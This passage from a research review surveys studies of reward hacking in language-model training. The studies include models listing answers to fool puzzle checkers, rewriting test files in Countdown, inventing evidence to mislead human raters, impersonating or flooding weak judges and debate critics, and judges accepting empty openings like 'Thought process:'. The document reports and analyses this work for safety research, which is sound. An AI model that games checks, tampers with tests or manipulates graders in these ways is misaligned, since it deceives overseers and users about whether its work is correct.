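A checker can be exploitable even without an odd rule about keywords. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) used puzzles that describe some trains and their cars, say which trains go east, and ask for a rule that explains it, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Many correct rules are possible, so the usual checker only tests whether the proposed rule gives the right directions for the trains in the puzzle. A model can pass this test by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a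 rule. To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed all the trains and cars and checked whether the same answer still worked, as a real rule would but a list of names would not.

On 1,000 puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini gave 0 such lists at its low setting for reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Real solutions also increased with reasoning effort, from 8% to 44% on the hardest puzzles. The larger GPT-5 phrased one of its lists to look like a rule, stating that a train goes east if it has this particular car or that one. Helff and colleagues report no lists from any model trained without RLVR and attribute the lists to RLVR. The comparison only partly supports this, because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two Olmo 3 models trained with RLVR also gave no lists.

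Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model for about 500 steps, one with the usual checker and one with the checker that renames the trains. With the usual checker, the rewarded score and the score for real rules rose together until about step 250. Then the rewarded score kept rising while the score for real rules levelled off, and by the end the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming checker, there was never a gap. Since the scores agreed for the first half of the run with the usual checker, lists must have been rare at first, and training seems to have amplified them. However, this is only one pair of runs.

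In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models access to the checker. The task is to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The model can edit both the file containing the puzzle and the file containing the test, and it gets a reward if the test passes. It can solve the puzzle, change the target to something easier, or rewrite the test so that it always passes. Only a separate calculation, not used in training, shows which of these it did.

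When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight ordinary models this way, two learned to tamper with the files and the other six got better at the puzzle. They then repeated the training with models that had not learned to tamper, but first had them imitate about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, which had occasionally tampered with the files when it couldn't find an answer. They kept every solution that passed the test, including tampered ones, so 1.2% of the examples involved tampering. Right after the imitation stage, the models still almost never tampered. But during reinforcement learning, two Qwen models came to tamper in 80–90% of their answers and gave up correct solutions they had previously been able to find. One Llama model of similar size stayed near zero.

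The tampering came from fewer than 200 examples, and reinforcement learning then raised it from almost nothing to most answers. The tampering model that the experimenters examined most closely rewrote the test, as in the examples, while a model that had learned to tamper through reinforcement learning alone changed the target. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the tampered examples beforehand, tampering stayed near zero for the whole run and the model solved more puzzles than under any other remedy they tried. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reports that adding a second reward, learned from the demonstrations, to the test result gives partial protection even with 10% of the examples tampered, but only if enough of the demonstrations are honest.

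### What decides between inheritance and amplification

Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, offer an explanation for these conflicting results. They start from the fact that, at the optimum, a penalty for drifting from the starting model preserves the proportions among accepted answers. To see why, take a single question and let $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$ be the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$. Training looks for the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

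$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[\frac{r(y)}{c} - \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Define a new distribution by multiplying each starting probability by $e^{r(y)/c}$ and dividing by a constant $Z$ so that the total is 1:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/c}}{Z}.$$

Taking logarithms and substituting, the objective becomes

$$\log Z - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best the model can do. A checker gives every accepted answer the same reward, so it multiplies all of their probabilities by the same factor. For a correct answer $g$ and an accepted error $h$,

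$$\frac{\pi^*(h)}{\pi^*(g)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(g)}.$$

Training of this kind makes rejected answers less common without changing the proportions among accepted ones. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, gives an accepted error 10% of the time and gives a rejected answer 60% of the time. If training multiplies the weight of accepted answers by 6, the weights become 1.8, 0.6 and 0.6, and the new percentages are 60, 20 and 20. A quarter of the accepted answers are still wrong, but the accepted error is now twice as common. So even if the model only inherits its errors from before training, people can end up with more wrong answers that the checker can't catch.

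The derivation assumes that the model can adjust its answers to each question separately. A neural network can't, because it uses the same parameters for every question. Suppose a model tends to give the same wrong answer to many questions, and the checker accepts it on some of them. Updates on those questions make the wrong answer more likely on all the questions, while updates on the questions where the checker rejects it make it less likely on all of them. Whether the model ends up giving the wrong answer more or less often depends on which effect is stronger.

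A simplified calculation shows where the balance lies. Let $V$ be the share of all answers that the checker accepts, and assume that it is the same for every question. An accepted answer then has an advantage of $1-V$ and a rejected one has $-V$. If the model gives the wrong answer equally often on every question, and a fraction $u$ of questions accept it, the average push is

$$u(1-V) - (1-u)V = u - V.$$

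When 60% of answers pass, an error that the checker accepts on 90% of questions gets a push of +0.3, and one that it accepts on 10% gets −0.5. As training raises the pass rate, an error has to be accepted on more questions to keep growing, so training can amplify an error early on and suppress it later. If the model gives the wrong answer mainly on questions where the checker accepts it, fewer updates push it down, and $u$ understates its chances of growing. Li and colleagues' full formula accounts for this and for how strongly an update on one question affects another. They treat this as one of several influences of similar size.

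The experimenters tested the idea on 64 multiplication problems with a network of about 100,000 parameters, small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer. The checker accepted the correct product and one wrong number for each problem. The experimenters varied how many problems shared the same wrong number, without changing the checker's overall error rate. Before training, 12.8% of the accepted answers were wrong, averaged over the problems. After training, the figure was 2.5% when each wrong number was accepted for only one problem and 16.0% when the same wrong number was accepted for all of them.

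The rise to 0.160 is less reliable than the fall. It is an average over ten runs, one of which ended at 0.56, and the median run finished slightly below the starting value. At three times the learning rate, the share rose in all ten runs, by 0.6 on average, and it rose by about as much under the sampling-based method that developers commonly use. Sharing one network among the problems isn't the main reason for the fall to 0.025, because wrong answers also became rare when Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy. In those copies, the correct answer was usually the more common of the two accepted answers and grew at the other's expense, but it no longer mattered how many problems had the same wrong number.

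In one of their experiments, they built a checker that accepted two wrong numbers for each problem, one shared by all problems and one specific to that problem. They then repaired half of its errors by removing either the shared number or the specific ones. After training, the model's accuracy was 98.7% with the shared number removed and 90.9% with the specific ones removed. At the higher learning rate, the difference was 38 points. Counting the remaining errors in an audit would have given the same total for both repairs, and the training reward was close to its maximum in every case.

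Li and colleagues suggest that this explains why earlier studies disagreed. A buggy program passes the tests of only one MBPP exercise, whereas rewriting the test file works on every Countdown puzzle. The other cases of amplification fit too, since listing the trains works on every train puzzle and writing "python" works on every sum. But nobody has measured how the models' errors were spread over the questions in those studies, and the MBPP errors stayed level where the toy model predicts a decline. Even a trick that works on every question can't be rewarded until a model produces it, and most of the models in the Countdown experiment never rewrote the test file until they had seen examples of it.

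The toy network is much simpler than a language model. Its answers are two digits long, so a shared error has to be the same number each time, whereas a language model could share a type of error that looks different on every question. The experimenters also introduced the wrong numbers during the network's earlier training, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would discover such an error.

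### Checking the reasons as well as the answer

People often want an oracle's reasons as well as its answer, and a checker that sees only the answer will accept a correct answer backed by bad reasoning. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, found a task where a program can grade reasons exactly. A set of rules allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as who is asking and what data the request involves. The model has to explain the decision by naming the features responsible. There are only 124,416 possible requests, so the program can work out which features determined each decision and score an explanation from 0 to 1 by how well it names those features and no others.

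The experimenters then damaged this perfect checker in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version for 150 steps. The model's true score before training was 0.731. The table gives both results where two runs used the same checker.

| Checker used for the reward | True score after training | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.838, 0.905 | The explanations improved |
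| Looks only at whether the decision is right | 0.714 | Training stalled |
| Asks whether the named features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | The model named too many features |
| Asks whether the relevant features are included | 0.692 | The model named too many features |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 | Little harm |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 | The noise drowned out the signal |
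| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 | The noise drowned out the signal |
| Confuses similar features | 0.844, 0.806 | Little harm |
| Uses rules with one rule missing | 0.875, 0.840 | Little harm |
| Has a language model read the explanation | 0.865 | Little harm |

An explanation that names every feature is sure to include the ones that matter, so the two checkers that didn't penalise irrelevant features rewarded longer and longer lists. In one explanation from late in training, the model named eight features when three had settled the decision. On new rules, the first of these checkers gave the model a score of 0.940, but the model's true score was 0.667. Someone reading such explanations would get the right decision but learn very little about the reasons for it.

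The checker that graded only the decision failed differently. The model already got almost every decision right, so all the answers in a group received the full reward, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Its explanations got slightly worse, but this didn't affect the reward.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues estimated how often each checker would rank the worse of two explanations higher. The checker that checked only decisions did this half the time, no better than chance, and the one that tested whether the features were enough did it about a fifth of the time. These estimates, together with a short trial run and whether each checker tended to score too high or too low, predicted the type of failure fairly well. A checker with one rule missing gives wrong scores but mostly ranks explanations correctly, and training depends on the ranking. A second implementation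 with other models reproduced the types of failure but not their size. The loss from naming too many features was 0.218 in the original experiment and between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten further runs, a difference the experimenters couldn't explain.

### Tests that demand what the question never mentioned

A checker that rejects correct answers can also teach a model to attend to its grader. In one experiment by Egashira and colleagues, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, a rule that appeared nowhere in the questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, the models learned to answer in Chinese.

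Real tests contain such demands. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 repair tasks taken from public software projects, with tests that the model doesn't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of the company's models did not consistently solve. In 35.5% of them, the tests required implementation details that a correct repair might not share, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention. For instance, one description mentions a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that repaired three faults, so models often fixed the described fault and still failed.

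If a developer trained a model on that task, a correct repair of only the reported fault would get no reward. Suppose one of eight attempts also repairs the other two faults, because the model remembers the project's history or guesses what the tests check. That attempt gets an advantage of +0.875 and the other seven get −0.125 each, so the update strengthens whatever led to the extra repairs. Unlike a typo in an answer key, an unstated requirement is often something a model can infer from how software projects usually develop.

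During the tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In its reasoning on one of them, it recalled a parameter introduced in a later version of the software and wrote, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." OpenAI presents this as evidence that the model had seen the solutions in its training data. The model was also thinking about its grader while doing the task, but one passage of reasoning isn't enough to tell whether reinforcement learning had encouraged the habit.

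OpenAI recommended a newer set of tasks, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after another audit. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are also broken. Some of their tests require features that the task descriptions don't mention, and others check so little that incomplete fixes pass.

Both sets are for measuring models, and outsiders can't tell how common such flaws are in the tasks that companies train on. The forum post *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* argues that the flaws are easy to create even with great care, and that a model trained on flawed tasks will learn to look for the grader's criteria and work towards those instead of the request. The post describes its ideas as speculative, and none of the experiments above tests this one directly. A fairly simple test would be to train two models on the same repairs, one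 with complete descriptions and one with some requirements left out, and compare how they handle new tasks.

### What small models and short runs can't show

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and few used models with more than 32 billion parameters. Results from Qwen models can be misleading. One Qwen model gained 21.4 points on a mathematics benchmark when trained with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Models from other families gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers still disagree about the reason, but the Qwen model may have already seen many of the problems, since it could complete more than half of them from their opening words. A Qwen model that does well with a flawed checker may therefore be drawing on its pretraining, and a different model might not do as well.

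An experiment's result can depend on the length of the run. In the train puzzles, an experiment that stopped at step 200 would have found no exploitation. The finished Olmo 3 model with 32 billion parameters gave no lists on the 1,000 puzzles, whereas its successor, which was trained with reinforcement learning for longer, gave 13. Zhang's runs of 400 and 800 steps are therefore good evidence about runs of that length, and Zhang doesn't extend the conclusion to longer runs or larger models.

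It isn't clear how model size would affect the results. The smallest GPT-5 model gave 368 lists and the largest gave 4, presumably because the largest could find the real rule more often. If so, stronger models exploit a given checker less on tasks they can do. But developers train stronger models on harder tasks, and a stronger model can find flaws that a small one would never come across.

These experiments also need a stricter test to count the accepted errors, which limits them to questions that somebody can already grade well. They measure what a model outputs, so most of them can't distinguish a habit that happens to pass from behaviour that depends on what the model believes about its checker. A transfer test by Khalifa and colleagues comes closest. After training three models on the Countdown puzzles, they gave the models ordinary programming exercises with a few of the tests visible.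 Among the programs that passed the visible tests, the share that copied the expected outputs or otherwise faked a solution rose from 3% to 38% in one model and from 4% to 41% in another. In the third it was 3% before reinforcement learning and 17% afterwards. Copying expected outputs is a different trick from rewriting the test or changing the target, so the models weren't simply repeating what they did in the puzzles. A general tendency to look for whatever passes would explain this, but so would a looser habit of taking shortcuts when tests are visible.

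## Training runs against human raters and model judges

An arithmetic checker compares the model's number with the correct one and ignores the rest of the answer. Human raters and model judges also read the model's argument that it is right, so a model can earn more reward by arguing more persuasively without being right more often. Testing whether models learn to persuade people in this way is harder than testing whether they exploit checkers, because researchers have to pay people to read the answers.

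### Raters with three minutes

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Wen and colleagues (2024) measured correctness and human approval separately from the training reward. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, which are far weaker than current ones.

One model answered questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens. It chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. The reward came from a reward model, which was trained on people's verdicts on such arguments in one run and on data from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare the replies of two models, in another.

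The other model wrote programs for APPS, a set of programming problems with about 34 tests each. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the experimenters watched how people check programs. These people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the experimenters rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. The correlation between this reward and a rater's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between two raters' verdicts.

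Then 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students graded answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether the model gave each answer before or after training. The readers had the passage and three minutes per answer. The students had ten minutes per answer and could run the program on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong answers that raters approved | Raters' verdicts that were wrong |
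|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward model for this task | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| APPS, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The figures for wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions it failed don't affect them. In the first row, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. Raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result, at least for the programs.

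The raters' comments give some idea of how the trained models got wrong answers accepted. On QuALITY, the model invented evidence even before training, but that evidence was often irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training it stuck to one answer and supported it with invented statistics, selective quotations and arguments whose causal errors were harder to spot. On the programming task, the trained model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests that a rater wrote, whereas the untrained model's usually failed the first. In one case the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the untrained model's passed 58.3%, but the rater accepted only the trained model's. The trained model also used fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so raters couldn't follow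 the logic and had to rely on their tests.

In a control run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the same models for correctness alone. Correctness went up, and approval of wrong answers rose much less than in the main runs. The reading model's arguments stayed unconvincing, and raters often marked themselves unsure. So the misleading arguments came from the choice of reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

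They also tried a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe had almost perfectly detected bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them when it saw a trigger, but it did little better than chance on the model from this experiment. A method that detects deliberately trained deception may therefore miss misleading answers that emerge from training on ordinary rewards. The failure doesn't show whether the model represented its answers as wrong.

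### What the reward model and the answering model couldn't see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this work and found problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models for QuALITY received the question, the two answers and the argument without the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The answering model received only about the first 480 tokens of each passage during training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll used GPT-4o to assess whether the shortened passages still contained enough to settle the question, and it classified about 88% as insufficient.

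When a model can't work out the answer and its grader can't check it, the model can gain little except by making a better argument. When the critics reran the original code, the trained models gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others, which alone would keep accuracy near 50%.

The critics then fixed the setup for the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, moved to a newer 8-billion-parameter model that could read it, had the model reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's prompt. Accuracy then rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%. When they put the shortened passages back but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They count this as an absence of reward hacking. Their definition is narrow because it excludes cases where the reward rises while accuracy stays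 at chance, which is close to what the human ratings showed in the original experiment.

The original researchers replied that they had withheld the passage on purpose, to imitate raters who don't have time to check a long source. They had never prompted the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving, and they said that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software. Chandna and colleagues point out that the original paper mentions none of this and presents the setup as a standard pipeline.

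The reply is fairly convincing about the reward model but much less convincing about the answering model. Many raters don't open the source, and questions hard enough to need an oracle may have no source to check. But developers normally give a model the text they are asking about. Because the model in the experiment didn't have the text, the results are very weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF trains a model to mislead, and the critics are right that the effect sizes are probably inflated.

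The critics didn't repeat the human ratings, and their findings don't change the fact that people with the passage in front of them approved more wrong answers after the training. They also didn't test the other reward model and did only small checks on APPS, where about a third of the problem descriptions were cut off and programs were limited to 384 tokens. The length limit might encourage dense code, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect there. They accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

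Because the text was missing, the reading model had no grounds for preferring either answer to most training questions. It learned to argue for a guess as if it had evidence, and it usually can't have been hiding an answer it knew.

### A judge weaker than the model it grades

A grader can have all the relevant text and still be worse at the task than the model it grades. Developers may soon face this routinely if they use each generation of models to grade the next, as some at Google DeepMind expect. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the situation with competition mathematics, training a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

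The judge received the problem and the model's written solution but no reference answer. It gave eight separate verdicts, and the reward was the share of them in the model's favour. The experimenters used the reference answers only to measure accuracy.

The reward rose throughout training, while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The judge's verdicts also became steadily less correlated with correctness. The model had learned to insert into its solutions comments that impersonated the judge, or the critic from the other version of the experiment. About 90% of solutions contained such comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. The model also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps and sometimes declared the problem flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

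The model scored much higher on its training problems than on new ones when a checker with the reference answers supplied the reward, but the gap was small when the judge supplied it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that what the model learned from the judge carried over better because a judge's weaknesses may be much the same on every problem, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that a wrong answer spread if a checker accepted it on many questions.

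Two simple remedies made the problem worse. Having the judge choose between two solutions led the model to exploit it faster, because the judge favored solutions for reasons other than correctness. Making the model write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy and made accuracy fall more steeply after the peak.

Other work suggests that the problem isn't specific to this judge. Using the same model as both student and judge doesn't avoid it, according to Zhou (2026) in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*. Zhou argues that such training wrongly assumes that a model's verdict on an answer it is shown tracks correctness. Judges can also be poor graders before anyone trains against them. In *Gaia2*, Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) compared graders with people's labels on 450 attempts at tasks in a simulated smartphone. When a judge was the only grader, just 53% of the attempts it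 accepted were successful. When a judge was combined with exact checks of what the model had done, the figure was 99%.

### Training against a critic

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through *debate*, a game in which two of them argue before a judge. They hoped that a judge who couldn't assess an answer alone could do so after hearing an opponent attack it. In Google DeepMind's version, a player called Alice solves the problem and a player called Bob criticises the solution. If six of the judge's eight verdicts favour Alice, Alice's reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25. The same model plays both parts and learns from both. After training, the developers use only Alice's first answer, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a post, so the critic's only purpose is to improve the reward.

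With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7%. A model trained directly on the reference answers peaked at 77.3%, which is roughly the best that a judge could hope to achieve. Debate therefore recovered

$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}=\frac{2.1}{4.7}\approx 0.45$$

of the accuracy lost by using a judge. The gain is only about two percentage points, and the 77.3 comes from a single run. The more useful result is that accuracy stayed near its peak for much of the training, while the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before. Developers who have no reference answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't simply stop there.

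Debate worked only when Kenton and colleagues limited the length of Bob's critiques, to 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs. In early experiments without a limit, Bob wrote more and more, won almost every debate because the judge favoured long critiques, and the model's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think the critic will probably exploit the judge unless something restrains it. The drawback of a limit is that some real errors take more than 150 words to explain.

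Even with the limit, Bob used capital letters, bold type and talk of catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. Some critiques identified steps that Alice had skipped, and others quibbled over the wording of the problem. Bob often made up quotations when the experimenters weakened the judge further by removing its private reasoning. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the ideal critic to a defence lawyer, who argues as hard as possible whatever the truth, and they would accept lies from Bob if Alice's answers improved. They admit that Bob's critiques fell short of this ideal.

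Instructions had little lasting effect on either player. Bob's usual prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and described misleading the judge as a failure of the role. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and a prompt asking for the strongest case against Alice led to the same behaviour. An instruction to be honest isn't much protection if the reward favours something else. In another experiment, the prompt told Alice to give wrong answers, but training overrode this too, and accuracy reached a similar peak.

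Debate relies on true claims being easier to defend than false ones, and one of the experiments casts some doubt on this. Kenton and colleagues trained Bob separately, using the reference answers. Bob learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge's signal was too noisy or that the judge kept to its initial assessment. A model that can tell which solutions are correct may thus still struggle to convince a weaker judge.

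Concurrent work by Wells and colleagues had less favourable results. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on easier mathematics problems, with a weaker Llama model as judge. The proposed solutions improved more under debate than without a critic, but the judge increasingly rejected correct ones. The critic had learned to condemn nearly everything in harsh language. In a longer version of the game, it first called the solution correct, then denounced it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The published curves come from a single random seed. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the task, because the Qwen model could already solve and judge most of the problems, and the experimenters had to limit its reasoning to leave room for improvement.

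The two groups disagree less than their headlines suggest. Both found that critics exploited the judge and that answers were more accurate with a critic than without one. Accuracy can improve even while the judge rejects most correct solutions, as long as correct solutions score higher than wrong ones, because training depends on the relative scores of answers to the same problem.

Other evidence on debate is mixed. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, had already found a benefit on QuALITY, but the experimenters assigned each debater a side, so a debater often had to defend the wrong answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate without training beat letting one model argue unopposed only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. Guan and Hou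 (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, studied a related game between a "prover" and an "estimator". They found that trained players exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play, although in theory the game rewards better behaviour.

The Google DeepMind result is still encouraging, since it shows that a critic can keep a weak judge useful for longer. But a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound objection from one that is merely confident on questions of history, medicine or policy than in mathematics, where the critic can point to a wrong step and the judge can check it.

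### Persuading a grader and triggering a flaw in one

An answer *persuades* a grader if it offers what looks like a reason to believe it. It *triggers a flaw* if the grader accepts it even though it offers no such reason. Persuasive wrong answers are likely to fool the people who use the oracle too, while an answer that triggers a flaw in one judge may look absurd to them.

In this section, only the experiment by Wen and colleagues shows that training made wrong answers better at fooling people, and only its QuALITY half clearly shows persuasion. The wrong programs also fooled people, but mostly by passing the simple tests that people tend to write, which is closer to exploiting a checker than to persuasion. The Google DeepMind experiments had no human raters. Some of Alice's tactics, such as writing with authority and skipping steps, might work on a hurried reader, but a remark like "The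 judge is convinced", which Alice wrote for the weakened judge, probably wouldn't.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest case of a model triggering a flaw in its judge during training. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, only had to check whether the model's answer matched a reference answer. The training collapsed, and the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. Many were just openings such as "Thought process:" or "Let's solve this problem step by step," which the judge kept accepting.

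Zhao and colleagues then gave ten empty answers of this sort, including a blank space and a single colon, to several judges on five sets of questions. Averaged across the answers and question sets, Llama 3 70B accepted 80.6% of them, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. Some individual rates were much higher than these averages. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, accepted a blank space as the answer to 57.7% of the problems in one mathematics set.

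Larger judges weren't reliably better at rejecting empty answers. Among Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters best balanced accuracy with resistance to empty answers, while those with 32 and 72 billion accepted more of them. Having the judge reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts helped in some cases and made results much worse in others. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped a lot in mathematics, cutting acceptance by the 72-billion-parameter judge from 87.6% to zero on one set of school problems. The judge may have been checking whether the reference answer fitted the question and hardly looking at the response, but this is a guess.

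This flaw was easy to repair. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 worked solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to a judge's training data. The two judges trained this way accepted 0.1% and 0.8% of the empty answers, none of which had appeared in the training data, and still agreed well with people on ordinary answers. Training a judge to resist persuasion is harder, because someone would first have to label the persuasive wrong answers correctly.

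### Predicting which flaw training will find

A judge may have many flaws, and training doesn't necessarily find the worst one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which one it would find first from two measurements taken before training. One is how often the model produces a certain kind of empty answer, and the other is how often the judge accepts it. They call the product *exposure*. With $N$ answers per training step,

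$$\text{rewarded answers per step} = N \times P(\text{model produces it}) \times P(\text{judge accepts it}).$$

The runs used 256 answers per step. If a model writes a phrase in 4% of its answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, training rewards the phrase about six times per step. A phrase that the judge accepts 90% of the time, but that appears in only 0.3% of answers, is rewarded less than once per step on average. The model should therefore learn to use the first phrase sooner, although the second exploits a bigger weakness in the judge.

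Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, seven judges and 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer, including a lone bracket and a fake system message. The model almost never produced them on its own (19 times in 174,760 answers), so the researchers first trained it to imitate examples that included them at controlled rates. The model came to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first kind of answer to increase sharply was the one with the highest exposure. It was the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs, and the one the model produced most often in only two. In six further runs, the researchers used pairs of answer types for which exposure and one of these two rates gave different predictions, and the prediction from exposure was correct every time.

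A judge's general accuracy was a poor guide to whether models would learn to exploit it. The study compared one judge with a version that its developers had trained further for grading. The further-trained version was more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted the lone bracket on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, models learned to exploit the further-trained judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

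Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The algorithm in these runs divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in the group, so in a group of eight with a fraction $q$ of answers accepted, an accepted answer has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}.$$

At the start of training, the more easily fooled judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones, so an accepted answer had an advantage of roughly 1.9 on hard problems and 0.7 on easy ones. On a hard problem, an empty answer may be the only one in its group to receive any reward. This is awkward for anyone who wants an oracle for hard questions, because each accepted error influences the model most on those questions.

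Exposure predicts only which trick spreads first. Once one trick appears in most of the answers, another can replace it if the judge accepts the other trick more often and the model still produces it occasionally. The model still learned to exploit the judge in all four runs where the experimenters blocked a trick, though it took 10 and 20 steps longer in the two runs where they blocked the previously dominant one.

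Without the planted examples, the small model didn't find any of these tricks within 300 steps. Newer judges also accept fewer of the tricks, though a single one can still work on most problems. Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and almost nothing else on the list. Qwen3.6-35B, from the same year, rejected nearly everything on the list but accepted the lone bracket on 84.7% of problems.

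The same reasoning suggests that training should produce persuasion much more easily than empty phrases. Before any reinforcement learning, the reading model in the 2024 experiment got about half its questions wrong, and raters approved more than 40% of its wrong answers. Roughly one answer in five was already an error that a rater would accept, so training had far more examples to reinforce than the 19 empty answers in 174,760. Raters aren't the reward model, and their mistakes don't all come from one trick that training could amplify. But the model was already inventing evidence before training, and its reward model had no passage to check that evidence against, so both factors in the product were probably high.

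## Confident answers the model has no grounds for

A model can state a falsehood confidently even when it has no rater to convince. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, because his birthday is in the autumn. Under the test that Ren and colleagues use, a model has no belief on a matter if it gives conflicting answers to the same neutral question, so DeepSeek-V3 probably had no belief about the birthday to misreport.

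Errors like this can start in pretraining, which involves no grader. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one from the others. Kalai and colleagues prove that if a pretrained model's probabilities are well calibrated, its error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appeared exactly once in the training text. That share is a standard estimate of how much a sample has missed altogether. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appeared only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by admitting that it doesn't know, but whether it learns to depends on how developers train it afterwards.

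### Why guessing pays

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model gives its best answer a probability $p$ of being correct, its expected score for answering is

$$p \times 1 + (1-p)\times 0 = p,$$

and its expected score for admitting ignorance is 0. Guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but its scoring guide might still rate an admission of ignorance below a passable answer with invented details.

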